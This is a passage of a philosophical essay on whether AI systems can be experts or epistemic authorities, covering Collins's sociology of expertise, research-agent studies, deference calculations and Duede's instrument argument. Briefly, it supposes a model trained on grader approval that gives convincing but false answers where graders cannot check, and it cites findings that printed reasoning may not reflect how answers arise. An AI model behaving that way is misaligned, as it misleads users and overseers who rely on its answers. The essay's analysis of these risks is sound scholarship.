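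This disagreement is partly about the word "expert", since both sides can agree that nobody should have believed Stapel's data. But they also disagree about where expertise has to come from. Collins and Evans require a person to have acquired it from a community, so a source that had never taken part in one would not be an expert however often it was right. Uygun Tunç asks whether the source is competent to answer the question and uses that competence responsibly, so an instrument can be part of an expert without having learned the language of the field.

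## Whether an AI system can hold contributory expertise

Collins and Evans hold that contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, comes from years spent among people who already have it. AI systems now prove theorems and carry out research tasks without having spent years among mathematicians or physicists. Either a system can gain contributory expertise without that experience, or adding results to a field is not enough to make it an expert.

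### Learning from talk and learning from print

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would match human fluency under hard questioning until it took a full part in human society. This argument draws on his view of expertise in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (2018). He holds that most of what experts know is tacit, and so defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised. The group need not be right, so by this definition alchemists were experts in alchemy.

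The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine would need a human body to be intelligent in the way people are. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied that people born with severe physical disabilities are as intelligent as anyone else. Collins largely sides with Lenat. He thinks a machine does not need a human body but does need social contact with people, which machines lack.

Language models partly make up for this by learning from what people write. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) says that they have become startlingly better at handling language, but that they have no moral compass because they fabricate as fluently as they report facts.

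Collins and Thorne apply the argument to science. A new idea usually begins as talk among a few specialists who know one another. They discard most of these ideas, and the rest pass into preprints and journals, and eventually into textbooks. A language model learns from the written stages of this process. Its answers are good once specialists have settled a question, because the written record is then consistent. While they are still arguing, the record is thin or contradictory, and it leaves out the conversations that matter most. A model can't make up for this by counting what physicists write about most often, because it would then reject every new idea at the start.

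So when a model gets better at answering a question, it may be because people have since worked out the answer and written it down, or because developers have corrected the model by hand. Collins and Thorne do not deny that better designs also help, and they leave open whether models understand anything.

They also accept that models could overcome the barrier. Someone could place a model that handles speech among gravitational wave physicists, where it might learn as Collins did over 45 years. Like him, it would still lack a physicist's general training. They think letting models learn from speech at large would be dangerous, because science depends on controlling who takes part in its conversations.

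### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne began testing their account in April 2025 by asking a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. Every model answered that they do not (there were 18 models according to the text, 19 according to the table). Their account predicts this for a settled question, but so does any account on which models are good at reporting what scientists think. Repeating the test may be more informative. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had just promised a huge research effort on the causes of autism, and Collins and Thorne plan to ask the models again to see whether new writing of doubtful quality changes their answers.

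Collins and Thorne's other test uses the Monty Hall problem. A game show host puts a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because the car is behind A with probability 1/3 and behind B with probability 2/3. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car, and it still gave the standard answer. Later versions handled the glass doors correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect that this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had stepped in.

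To test this, Collins and Thorne invented a version that nobody had discussed, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game with a car and two goats. All 20 models on their panel said the contestant should switch. Of 14 people, they excluded four, two who gave no explanation and two who disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability 2/3, or take the goat already shown in box C if the rules allow it.

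The models and the people did not face the same task. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution explained, so they had a reason to look for how the new one differed. The models got only the new question, and their answer is correct for anyone who wants the car.

One of Collins's own trials is also hard for the theory to explain. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT solved this version perfectly. Probably no one had published a solution to that puzzle, and Collins and Thorne admit they do not know how the model did it.

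They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, because their paper will have added it to the written record. Solving it then would not count against their claim, which can be tested only with puzzles that are not yet in that record.

Models can fail on settled questions too. Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases where people have written so much about a standard problem that a model misses a small change to it. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, which fits Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts alive. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that had room for both, and got a plan with needless trips back and forth.

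By June 2026 Collins's group had sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, with an example of each. Three concern reflexivity, which includes judging the limits of one's own expertise before speaking. Four arise in the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The group attributes the failures mainly to where models get their information.

Examples show that these failures happen, but not how often, or whether the same system would fail at harder work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. If so, a model's mistake about a dead cat is weak evidence about what it could contribute to physics.

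### Hypernormal science and the Riemann hypothesis

In one large concession, Collins and Thorne say they see no reason why machines should not contribute valuably to "hypernormal" fields. *Hypernormal science and its significance*, by Collins, Shrager and colleagues, uses this term for fields where scientists agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that a student has absorbed them all by the end of a PhD. Progress in these fields, which include molecular biology, consists of solving many set puzzles and is limited only by time and resources.

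Hypernormal science still rests on tacit knowledge, but Collins thinks much of it involves actions people perform in a machine-like way. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, whereas a greeting has to change with the people present. A machine can copy the salute without understanding the society it comes from.

AlphaFold fits this concession well, but the mathematics of 2026 does not. In a paper published in April, Collins and Thorne wrote that language models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought. Seven months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude.

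A defender could credit the original thought to Alpöge, and some of it may have been his, but he says Claude was well ahead of him near the end. The result is also hard to describe as a literature search.

The better reply is that mathematics is hypernormal, meaning that its practitioners agree on procedures and the field lacks only labour. Mathematics meets the first condition, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is correct without anyone having to persuade anyone else. But mathematicians did not think the second condition held for the Riemann hypothesis, which they had failed to prove since 1859 and expected to require new ideas.

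They may have been wrong. Nobody has understood the proof yet, so nobody can say whether it contains a new idea or a vast combination of old ones. If it is a combination, the problem needed only labour. But if people can discover that a problem was hypernormal only after a machine has solved it, the concession protects the theory from any counterexample. Collins and Thorne come close to this when they write that any domain in which computers generate contributory knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal".

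If the claim that machines cannot think originally is treated as testable, it is false for mathematics. A narrower claim still holds, that machines do best where people can check an answer without first agreeing on what would make it a good one. This advantage depends on how answers are checked and has little to do with whether the machine learned from conversation or from written text.

### How AI systems perform on research tasks

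Most research has no proof checker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Performance varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

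These are tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the success rates may not hold for the work they kept. In OpenAI's first set of measurements, published in September and also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed many open-ended tasks, where success is hardest to define. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention.

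The same post reports that by August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

AI systems can still contribute a great deal to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. On Cotra's reading, AI has already made Anthropic's progress at least twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities AI systems need for such research are also becoming harder to measure.

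Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the open-ended work that such figures tend to miss in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

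The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found the fault and fixed it. Both agents started from hypotheses much like the authors' own.

Even so, the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and they finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. In the study of changing data, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

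AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found, including that one. But their reviews mixed fatal faults with trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8, but the failures do not seem specific to it, because GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scores agents' results and logs with fixed rules and reaches a similar conclusion. It describes current agents as "engineering optimizers" that can improve a working system within a bounded task but are not yet fully autonomous researchers.

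OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026) is a field report on scientists outside AI research who used coding agents to modernise software for genomics and other data-rich fields. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the agents in its eight cases as successful at updating and speeding up old programs, but notes that much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results. The agents could not judge whether the science was right. Genomics is close to Collins's example of a hypernormal field, so he might have expected the agents to be useful there. The cases concern the analysis of experimental data, and do not show whether a machine could learn the craft of laboratory bench work.

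### Ability, tacit knowledge and membership

Whether AI systems can hold contributory expertise depends on which part of the concept one considers essential. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen (2014) found substantial inconsistencies in how Collins and Evans used the two terms. Collins and Evans themselves have called the relationship between the two "ambivalent and unsatisfactory".

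*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) defines contributory expertise as the ability to contribute to an area of practical accomplishment. If that ability is sufficient, current AI systems have contributory expertise in parts of several fields. The evidence is the proofs and protein structures they have produced, and the routine success of AI agents at research tasks. AI systems fail at many other tasks, but so do human experts, who can usually practise only a narrow speciality.

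The definition is least clear where the practice consists of using language. Collins and colleagues admit they cannot say whether literary critics or peer reviewers have contributory expertise or only interactional expertise, which is fluency without the ability to practise. A mathematician's main product is also written argument. In such a field, a language model that becomes fluent enough may go from talking about the work to doing it without learning any separate skill.

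A stricter definition requires the group's tacit knowledge. American Scientist describes contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity, and *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2014) defends the place of tacit knowledge against Goddiksen. The evidence on whether AI systems meet this definition is mixed. Agents can learn some unwritten knowledge by trying things and seeing what breaks, as with the missing directory. The laser builders might have found the problem with their long wire the same way if they could have tried hundreds of layouts in a day. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents now supply much of the local knowledge that people once had to get from colleagues.

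The agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked a sense of which faults were fatal and when to abandon an approach. The gravitational wave physicists used this kind of knowledge to decide which papers to ignore. On this evidence, current systems have some of a research group's tacit knowledge but not enough to participate fully.

Collins's imitation game suggests a more direct test. A physicist could question a language model and a colleague about matters on which physicists in the field had changed their minds in the past few months but had not yet published. A model that had learned only from published work should fail, as Collins did on underground detectors, but one that had spent those months working with the group might pass.

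The most demanding definition of contributory expertise is that it comes from belonging to a specialist group. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines it this way, in keeping with Collins's 2018 definition of an expert. Full members meet the group's standards, but they also argue about what those standards should be and sometimes change them. No current AI system has this role. At OpenAI, people decide which results to pursue, and in mathematics, people drew up and signed the Leiden Declaration on how to treat work by machines. AI reviewers apply standards that people set. Machines may cause a field to change its standards, as the telescope did, without taking part in the argument about what those standards should be.

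A system's exclusion does not prove that it is incapable, however. Collins and Evans count the Cumbrian sheep farmers as experts even though scientists ignored them. But the farmers belonged to their own community, which had taught them and could correct them. To become a member of such a community, a system would need colleagues who treated its objections as reasons to change their practice. They would probably also want it to answer for its mistakes, which no machine can do according to the necessary trust view.

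### Correct answers to unimportant questions

Suppose a system can predict with 98% accuracy whether a given compound will dissolve in a given liquid. Its answers save chemists months of work when they choose the questions, but when the system chooses them, it produces 10,000 answers about compounds that nobody can make or would want.

This system can contribute, but it lacks the chemists' tacit sense of what matters and could not help set their standards. These limits need not worry a chemist who relies on its answers. The film scanners in the charm experiment did not have to judge whether the cross section was worth measuring. Similarly, many doctoral students begin with a question their supervisor chose.

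A more serious problem is that a system may also be unable to tell which evidence matters. Suppose the chemists ask whether a compound will dissolve in anything. The system tries six liquids at room temperature, finds that none dissolves it, and reports that the compound is insoluble. A chemist would have heated the liquids or tried a seventh. The question was a good one, but the answer may be false because the system stopped before it had enough evidence. The NeurIPS agent made a similar mistake when it gave up on signals from inside the model.

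A proof checker rejects a mathematical proof that leaves out a case, but experiments have no such safeguard. Someone who relies on a machine's experimental result therefore needs a reason to think that the machine, or a person supervising it, can tell when the evidence is sufficient, even if neither knew that the question was worth asking.

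## Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority, and how far to defer to it

A chemist can have good reason to accept a prediction from a system she would not call an expert on chemistry. It may be enough that the system is much more likely than she is to be right. Such a source is an epistemic authority for her, meaning it is so much better placed than she is on the subject that its claims deserve special weight.

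### Authority for one person and not for another

Being an authority, unlike being an expert, depends on who is asking. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, borrows an example from Michel Croce of a grandmother who tells her grandchild how fish breathe. She is an authority for the child although she knows little about fish by a biologist's standards. However, the gap between the two people has to be large. If one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second.

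On Alvin Goldman's 2018 definition, an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it than most people, fewer false ones, and a very substantial number of true beliefs. A machine can meet this definition only if it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether machines do. If language models have beliefs, they probably have more true ones about almost any field than most people do. But most people have no false beliefs about the shapes of proteins, because they have no beliefs about them. If AlphaFold's 200 million predictions counted as beliefs and one in ten were wrong, it would have 20 million false beliefs. Human experts face the same difficulty, so Goldman's definition works better if it requires a smaller share of false beliefs rather than a smaller number.

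Functional accounts base epistemic authority on what a source can do for the person who consults it. For Jäger, a source is an authority for someone who correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach her epistemic goals, such as finding out the truth, because it is in a much better position than she is. He mainly has people in mind, and suggests that the authority of instruments and theories derives from the people who produced them.

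Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this definition to machines and concludes that some probably qualify. He answers the objection that machines have no beliefs by arguing that we should give up accounts of authority that require beliefs, because AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that people merely use AI systems as they use thermometers.

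Rico Hauswald reaches a similar conclusion in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025). According to Mizrahi's "No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs" (2025), Hauswald was struck by how closely consulting a language model resembles consulting an expert. He considered denying that models are authorities, accepting that they have mental states, or changing the standard account of authority so that it no longer requires mental states. He chose the third. On his account, people defer to a model when they treat its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to be believed. The outputs deserve this treatment if they are reliably connected with the truth.

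Bell objects that this account would make a tree's rings an authority, since they reliably indicate its age. Hauswald could exclude tree rings by requiring that an authority answer many different questions about a subject. But the example shows that we should sometimes defer to a source whether or not it counts as an authority. Someone who guesses that a tree is 80 years old and then counts 112 rings should abandon the guess.

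*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) sets a higher standard. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's abilities and character, and argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. These systems can have only "weak authority in certain contexts", according to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. But a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority.

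A radiologist who knows when her tumour classifier tends to fail might form such a pair with it. It is harder to see who could form one with Claude in the Riemann hypothesis case, since no mathematician understands the proof either.

The virtue account and the functional accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the virtue account mainly denies that AI systems are experts, while the functional accounts hold that they can be authorities. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make this point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, where they defend the comparison between AI and human experts against Boisseau. They argue that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert.

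### What a patient knows about a doctor

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that an opaque AI system can relate to its user much as an expert relates to a layman. Patients trust doctors without understanding how they reach a diagnosis, because medical boards license competent doctors and can withdraw the licences of bad ones. Ross thinks people who demand transparent AI mostly want a way to tell whether it is trustworthy, and institutions might provide one without making the AI transparent.

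Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts. In matters where mistakes could do serious harm, people may rely on an opaque model only if:

- neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on that scale;
- no transparent model could do it in practice;
- nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

Ross expects many systems already in use to fail these conditions. If a bank can assess loans equally well with a model its staff understand, it has no good reason to use one they don't.

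The comparison works well for an individual user, but less well for the institutions that are supposed to protect her. A medical board includes doctors who can follow another doctor's reasoning. Nobody on a board overseeing opaque models could follow the models' reasoning, so the board would have to rely on testing.

Ross admits that society has had little time to learn which ways of certifying AI work. She tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, or complete passes through its training data, instead of years. But the number of epochs doesn't measure how well a model performs, just as the number of times a student has read a textbook doesn't give patients a reason to trust her diagnoses.

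Her other suggestion is more promising. If several models with different designs and training data reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence for it, much as it is when independently trained doctors agree.

### Sources that do not care about the truth

Mizrahi argues that language models deserve no epistemic respect if they are "bullshit machines". The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who speaks without caring whether what he says is true. Wyatt writes in *Output first* that Hicks and colleagues made the influential case for applying the term to language models in 2024. Mizrahi also argues that models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Many philosophers give a similar reason for denying that people can trust machines in the thick sense.

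In a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". On his functional account, an authority's outputs must be reliably connected with the truth, but the authority doesn't have to care about the truth, just as a thermometer doesn't have to care about the temperature. Wyatt likewise proposes judging language models by the quality of their outputs.

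This reply is right about sources whose reliability people have measured. We distrust people who don't care about the truth because they are often wrong. If we already know how often a machine is wrong on the kind of question we are asking, learning that it doesn't care about the truth adds nothing to what we know about its reliability.

The objection has more force when people cannot check the answers. Suppose developers train a model by rewarding answers that human graders approve of. On questions the graders can check, they will mostly approve of true answers, and the model will learn to give them. On harder questions, they may approve of whatever sounds convincing. The model could then have an excellent record on the questions graders can check and a poor record, which nobody has measured, on the harder ones.

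*Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) cites research that found AI models had become more willing to answer questions they get wrong. People who can check such an answer themselves can catch the mistake, but it may go unnoticed on a question that no human can settle. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof checker can catch the errors.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who was learning to fly when his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, Bocheński decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him. The story raises the question of whether Bocheński should have ignored his own calculations or only given them less weight.

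Linda Zagzebski argues that a person who defers to an authority should set his own reasons aside entirely. According to her preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". She adds that he can set his reasons aside without forgetting them.

Her main argument, which she takes from Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose a doctor judging whether moles are cancerous is right 70 per cent of the time, and an AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. Each is equally accurate on cancerous and harmless moles, half the moles are cancerous, and the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. If the doctor always accepts the system's answer, she will be right 95 per cent of the time. If she follows her own view in half the cases where they disagree, she will be right only 82.5 per cent of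 the time. So it seems she can do as well as the system only by letting its judgment replace hers.

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. He also thinks the argument for preemption is especially tempting when applied to AI, because some specialised systems are very accurate and don't get tired.

His first objection is that no authority has considered everything. A patient may know something that her doctor does not. Users of an AI system may be so impressed by its record that they assume it has already considered their reasons. They would then discard good evidence that they might have mentioned to a human doctor.

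Jennifer Lackey raises the second objection. She argues that people who grow up among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and preemption then requires them to drop any reasons they have for doubt. Lange argues that AI makes this situation harder to notice, because it can shape what people read without their knowledge and does not hesitate or show self-doubt as people do. Jäger replies to Lackey that an extremist leader is not an authority, since he is not better placed to know the truth. This reply protects the definition of authority but doesn't help the follower, who cannot tell a real authority from a false one.

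Many language models now print their reasoning, including apparent doubts, but this may not solve the problem Lange describes. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that the printed steps do not always match the process that produced the answer. They argue that the steps can still make a system look like a careful thinker and encourage people to defer to it. They also report that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

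Lange's third objection is that preemption makes people set aside good reasons of their own. A human authority can often supply better ones, but an opaque system may supply only a verdict. A doctor who defers to such a system instead of using her own medical reasoning cannot say why the diagnosis is right.

The first two objections are mostly about people who defer to the wrong source or trust it too much. They show that preemption is a risky habit, but they don't show that it would go wrong for someone who knew exactly how reliable the system was. The third objection applies even to her, because she loses understanding, though her belief may be as likely to be true as before.

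### When to withhold deference

Lange proposes that people weigh an AI authority's output together with their own reasons, a position known as the total-evidence view. By default they should defer strongly, but they should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
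- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Defenders of preemption can accept most of this list. If a system is biased or the question is outside its area, it may not be an authority on that question. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, also allows laymen to reject a supposed authority when other authorities disagree with it.

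The real dispute is over novel evidence. In an example from Grundmann and Jan Constantin, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layman looks on a clear evening and does not see it. Grundmann and Constantin agree that the layman should use what he saw, but say the question is then outside the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger objects that this would also be true if the layman did see the comet, so confirming a prediction would remove the astronomer's authority over it. It is simpler to say that the layman has strong evidence and should count it.

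Lange's rule is unclear in one common case, when the doctor disagrees with the system about a mole but has no special evidence and none of the four conditions holds. Under the rule, she should defer. If deferring means adopting the system's 95 per cent, the rule is preemption with some exceptions. If it means giving the system's answer great weight, her own view still affects the conclusion, and one can calculate by how much.

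### Seventy per cent against ninety-five

Out of 1,000 moles, the doctor and the system will both be right on 665 and both wrong on 15. Only the system will be right on 285, and only the doctor on 35. They will therefore disagree on 320 moles, and the system will be right on 285 of those, or about 89 per cent. They will agree on 680 and be right on 665 of those, or about 98 per cent.

Under preemption, she would be 95 per cent confident in the system's answer in both cases. That is the correct average over all 1,000 moles, but it is too high when she and the system disagree and too low when they agree. Since 89 per cent is still well above half, she should accept the system's answer in every case. The track-record argument therefore shows that she should not overrule the system, but not that she should ignore her own view.

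Her view could be useful even though it never changes the diagnosis. If the hospital can afford biopsies for only 320 of the moles, it should choose the 320 on which she and the system disagree. Those biopsies would reveal 35 of the system's 50 mistakes, whereas 320 chosen at random would reveal about 16.

How far her view should change her confidence depends on how good she is:

| How often the doctor is right | Confidence in the system's answer if she disagrees | Confidence in the system's answer if she agrees |
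|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 93% | 97% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 90% | 68% | 99% |

If a person can only guess, her own view adds nothing, so weighing it gives the same result as preemption. Jäger describes moderate critics of preemption who accept it when the person is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

People often misjudge their own ability, which is a better argument for preemption than the one about track records. A doctor who believes she is right 90 per cent of the time, but is really guessing, would lower her confidence in the system from 95 to 68 per cent whenever she disagreed with it, even though she should leave it unchanged. Someone who has no idea how good her own judgment is may do better to ignore it.

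The calculation also assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose that all 50 of the system's mistakes are on unusual moles that she gets wrong too. She is still right about 700 of the 1,000, but now the system is right every time they disagree, so her disagreement should make her more confident in the system. If she is wrong about 36 of those 50 moles, she learns nothing from her own view about whether the system is right. Her view is therefore worth adding only if she is right often enough in the cases where the system fails, and her overall accuracy doesn't show whether she is.

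Two of Lange's conditions can lead her to reject the system's answer altogether. Suppose she has a laboratory test that is right 99 per cent of the time, while the system has seen only a photograph. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the test is right. Or suppose a second system, also right 95 per cent of the time and with independent errors, disagrees with the first. Their answers cancel out, and she should be 70 per cent confident in her own view. If her own view were only a guess, she should suspend judgment.

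### When no human has a view

Suppose a railway's signalling is so complicated that no engineer can tell whether the railway is safe, and an AI system reports that it is. On the preemption view, the report replaces the engineers' own reasons, and on the total-evidence view it is weighed together with them, but these engineers have none. If they know that the system is right about such railways 95 per cent of the time, then on both views they should be 95 per cent confident.

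But people can measure the system's accuracy only on railways they can assess in some other way. If no engineer can assess this railway, it may be unlike those. Suppose the engineers are 80 per cent sure that the system's record carries over to this railway, and think that the system would otherwise do no better than chance. Starting from even odds, they should be 86 per cent confident that the railway is safe (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5). A defender of preemption can accept this figure, because the extra doubt is about whether the system is an authority on this question.

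The engineers have also lost some of the protection that Lange's conditions give a doctor. Jäger calls an authority "unique" if it has no superiors or equals in its field. If the system is a unique authority on railways like this, no similarly reliable source can contradict it. The engineers can still look for bias in its verdicts on simpler railways, but they cannot be sure it would show up there.

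They may still get novel evidence, since people who cannot assess an answer can sometimes observe its consequences. The layman did not need to know astronomy to see that there was no comet. Similarly, if all the signals are working and the drivers obey them, an engineer who sees two trains on the same stretch of track should reject the system's verdict, even if she does not know where it went wrong.

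## Learned models as instruments rather than informants

If scientists could treat learned models as instruments, like thermometers or telescopes, they would need only good reason to think that the models' outputs are right. They would not have to settle whether the models are experts, hold beliefs or deserve trust.

### What supports reliance on an instrument

People usually know how an instrument works, have calibrated it against known standards, and know when it fails, and its maker answers for it. A Geiger counter meets all these conditions. Duede (2022) explains in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a particle of radiation entering the tube knocks an electron loose from the gas inside. An electric field drives that electron into other atoms, knocking loose more electrons, until the pulse is large enough to measure. The owner can check the counter against a source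 of known strength. The counter may read too low in very intense radiation because the tube needs a moment to recover after each pulse, and the manufacturer can say at what level this starts to matter.

Relying on an instrument does not always require a theory of how it works. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though nobody at the time could properly explain how lenses magnify, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

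Calibration can then provide most of the justification for relying on an instrument, but only if the instrument behaves regularly. Someone whose thermometer reads 1 degree in melting ice and 101 degrees in boiling water can subtract 1 from every reading, including those at temperatures she never checked. This is sensible because mercury expands steadily between those two points.

Duede follows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who argued in 2020 that the grounds for relying on an instrument differ from the grounds for believing a speaker. A user who doubts a thermometer's reading cannot ask it for reasons and has to turn to the people who made or tested it.

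### Duede's argument for a new category

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on learned models, but he argues that none of the familiar explanations for why they are justified is enough.

One possible reason to trust a learned model is its past accuracy. The record of learned models in general is little help, partly because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported. Developers do test each particular model on data held back from training, but the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. Models that do equally well on the test cases can behave very differently on data from other sources, a problem known as underspecification.

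*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) mentions the well-known example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose a test set contains 500 wolves, all on snow, and 500 huskies, all on grass. One model has learned to detect snow and another to recognise the animals' faces, and each gets 980 pictures right. On 100 new pictures of wolves on grass, the second model should still get about 98 right, while the first will get almost all wrong. The developers could not have told from the test scores which model they had.

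Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Even if a test set includes many unusual cases, new ones will still come up when the model is used. Scientists would normally respond by examining how the model represents its subject, but they cannot do that if the model is opaque.

Another answer is that learned models are like physical instruments, but their reliability has a different source. A Geiger counter is reliable because a physical process connects the radiation to the reading. A learned model is a mathematical function whose outputs anyone with enough time could work out on paper, so its reliability does not come from the physics of the computer it runs on.

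The difference between learned models and physical instruments is partly one of degree. A camera connected to a classifier is also part of a causal chain, and a model whose training has finished is as fixed as a mercury thermometer. But a learned model can give very different outputs for two inputs that look much alike to us, so testing it on some inputs reveals less about its outputs on others than testing a thermometer in an ice bath reveals about its readings at 25 degrees.

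Scientists also use instruments that rest on theory, such as computer simulations. Nobody can follow every step when a computer simulates a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from another pendulum. But physicists know which equations the program solves, which method of approximation it uses and when that method works. For a learned model, they know the arithmetic but not the rules that the arithmetic carries out. Most attempts to interpret such models are local, which means they estimate how the output would change if one input changed slightly. These estimates do not reveal general rules or where those rules fail.

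The remaining possibility is that scientists rely on models as they rely on experts. Like Hardwig, Duede holds that this reliance is justified only if somebody has the evidence, as when a physicist accepts a theorem because a mathematician has proved it. Even if a learned model has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them. Local interpretation doesn't solve this problem, because we don't normally work out an expert's reasons by estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question.

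Duede concludes that reliance on learned models needs a new category of justification. He expects this justification to come from experiments on the models, using methods scientists once reserved for studying nature.

The argument shows that a test score is not enough when a model is used on new kinds of cases, but it is less convincing when the cases stay the same. A laboratory that photographs one type of cell every day, with the same microscope and stain, may need little more than a good record and an occasional check. Knowing how far the evidence from past tests extends matters more than whether we call this a new category.

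### What the designers know

In *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, Kieval and Westerblad reply that designers have principled grounds for relying on a model even when nobody can explain it, because the designers have learned through trial and error which designs make a model pick up patterns that hold for new data. Kieval and Westerblad call this pragmatic understanding and illustrate it with AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind described in 2021.

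A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits beside a negatively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the shape together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein becomes less stable unless another mutation reverses the other. So when two positions tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close together in the fold, even if they are far apart on the chain. The designers therefore chose a transformer, a type of network that is good at finding links between distant parts of a sequence.

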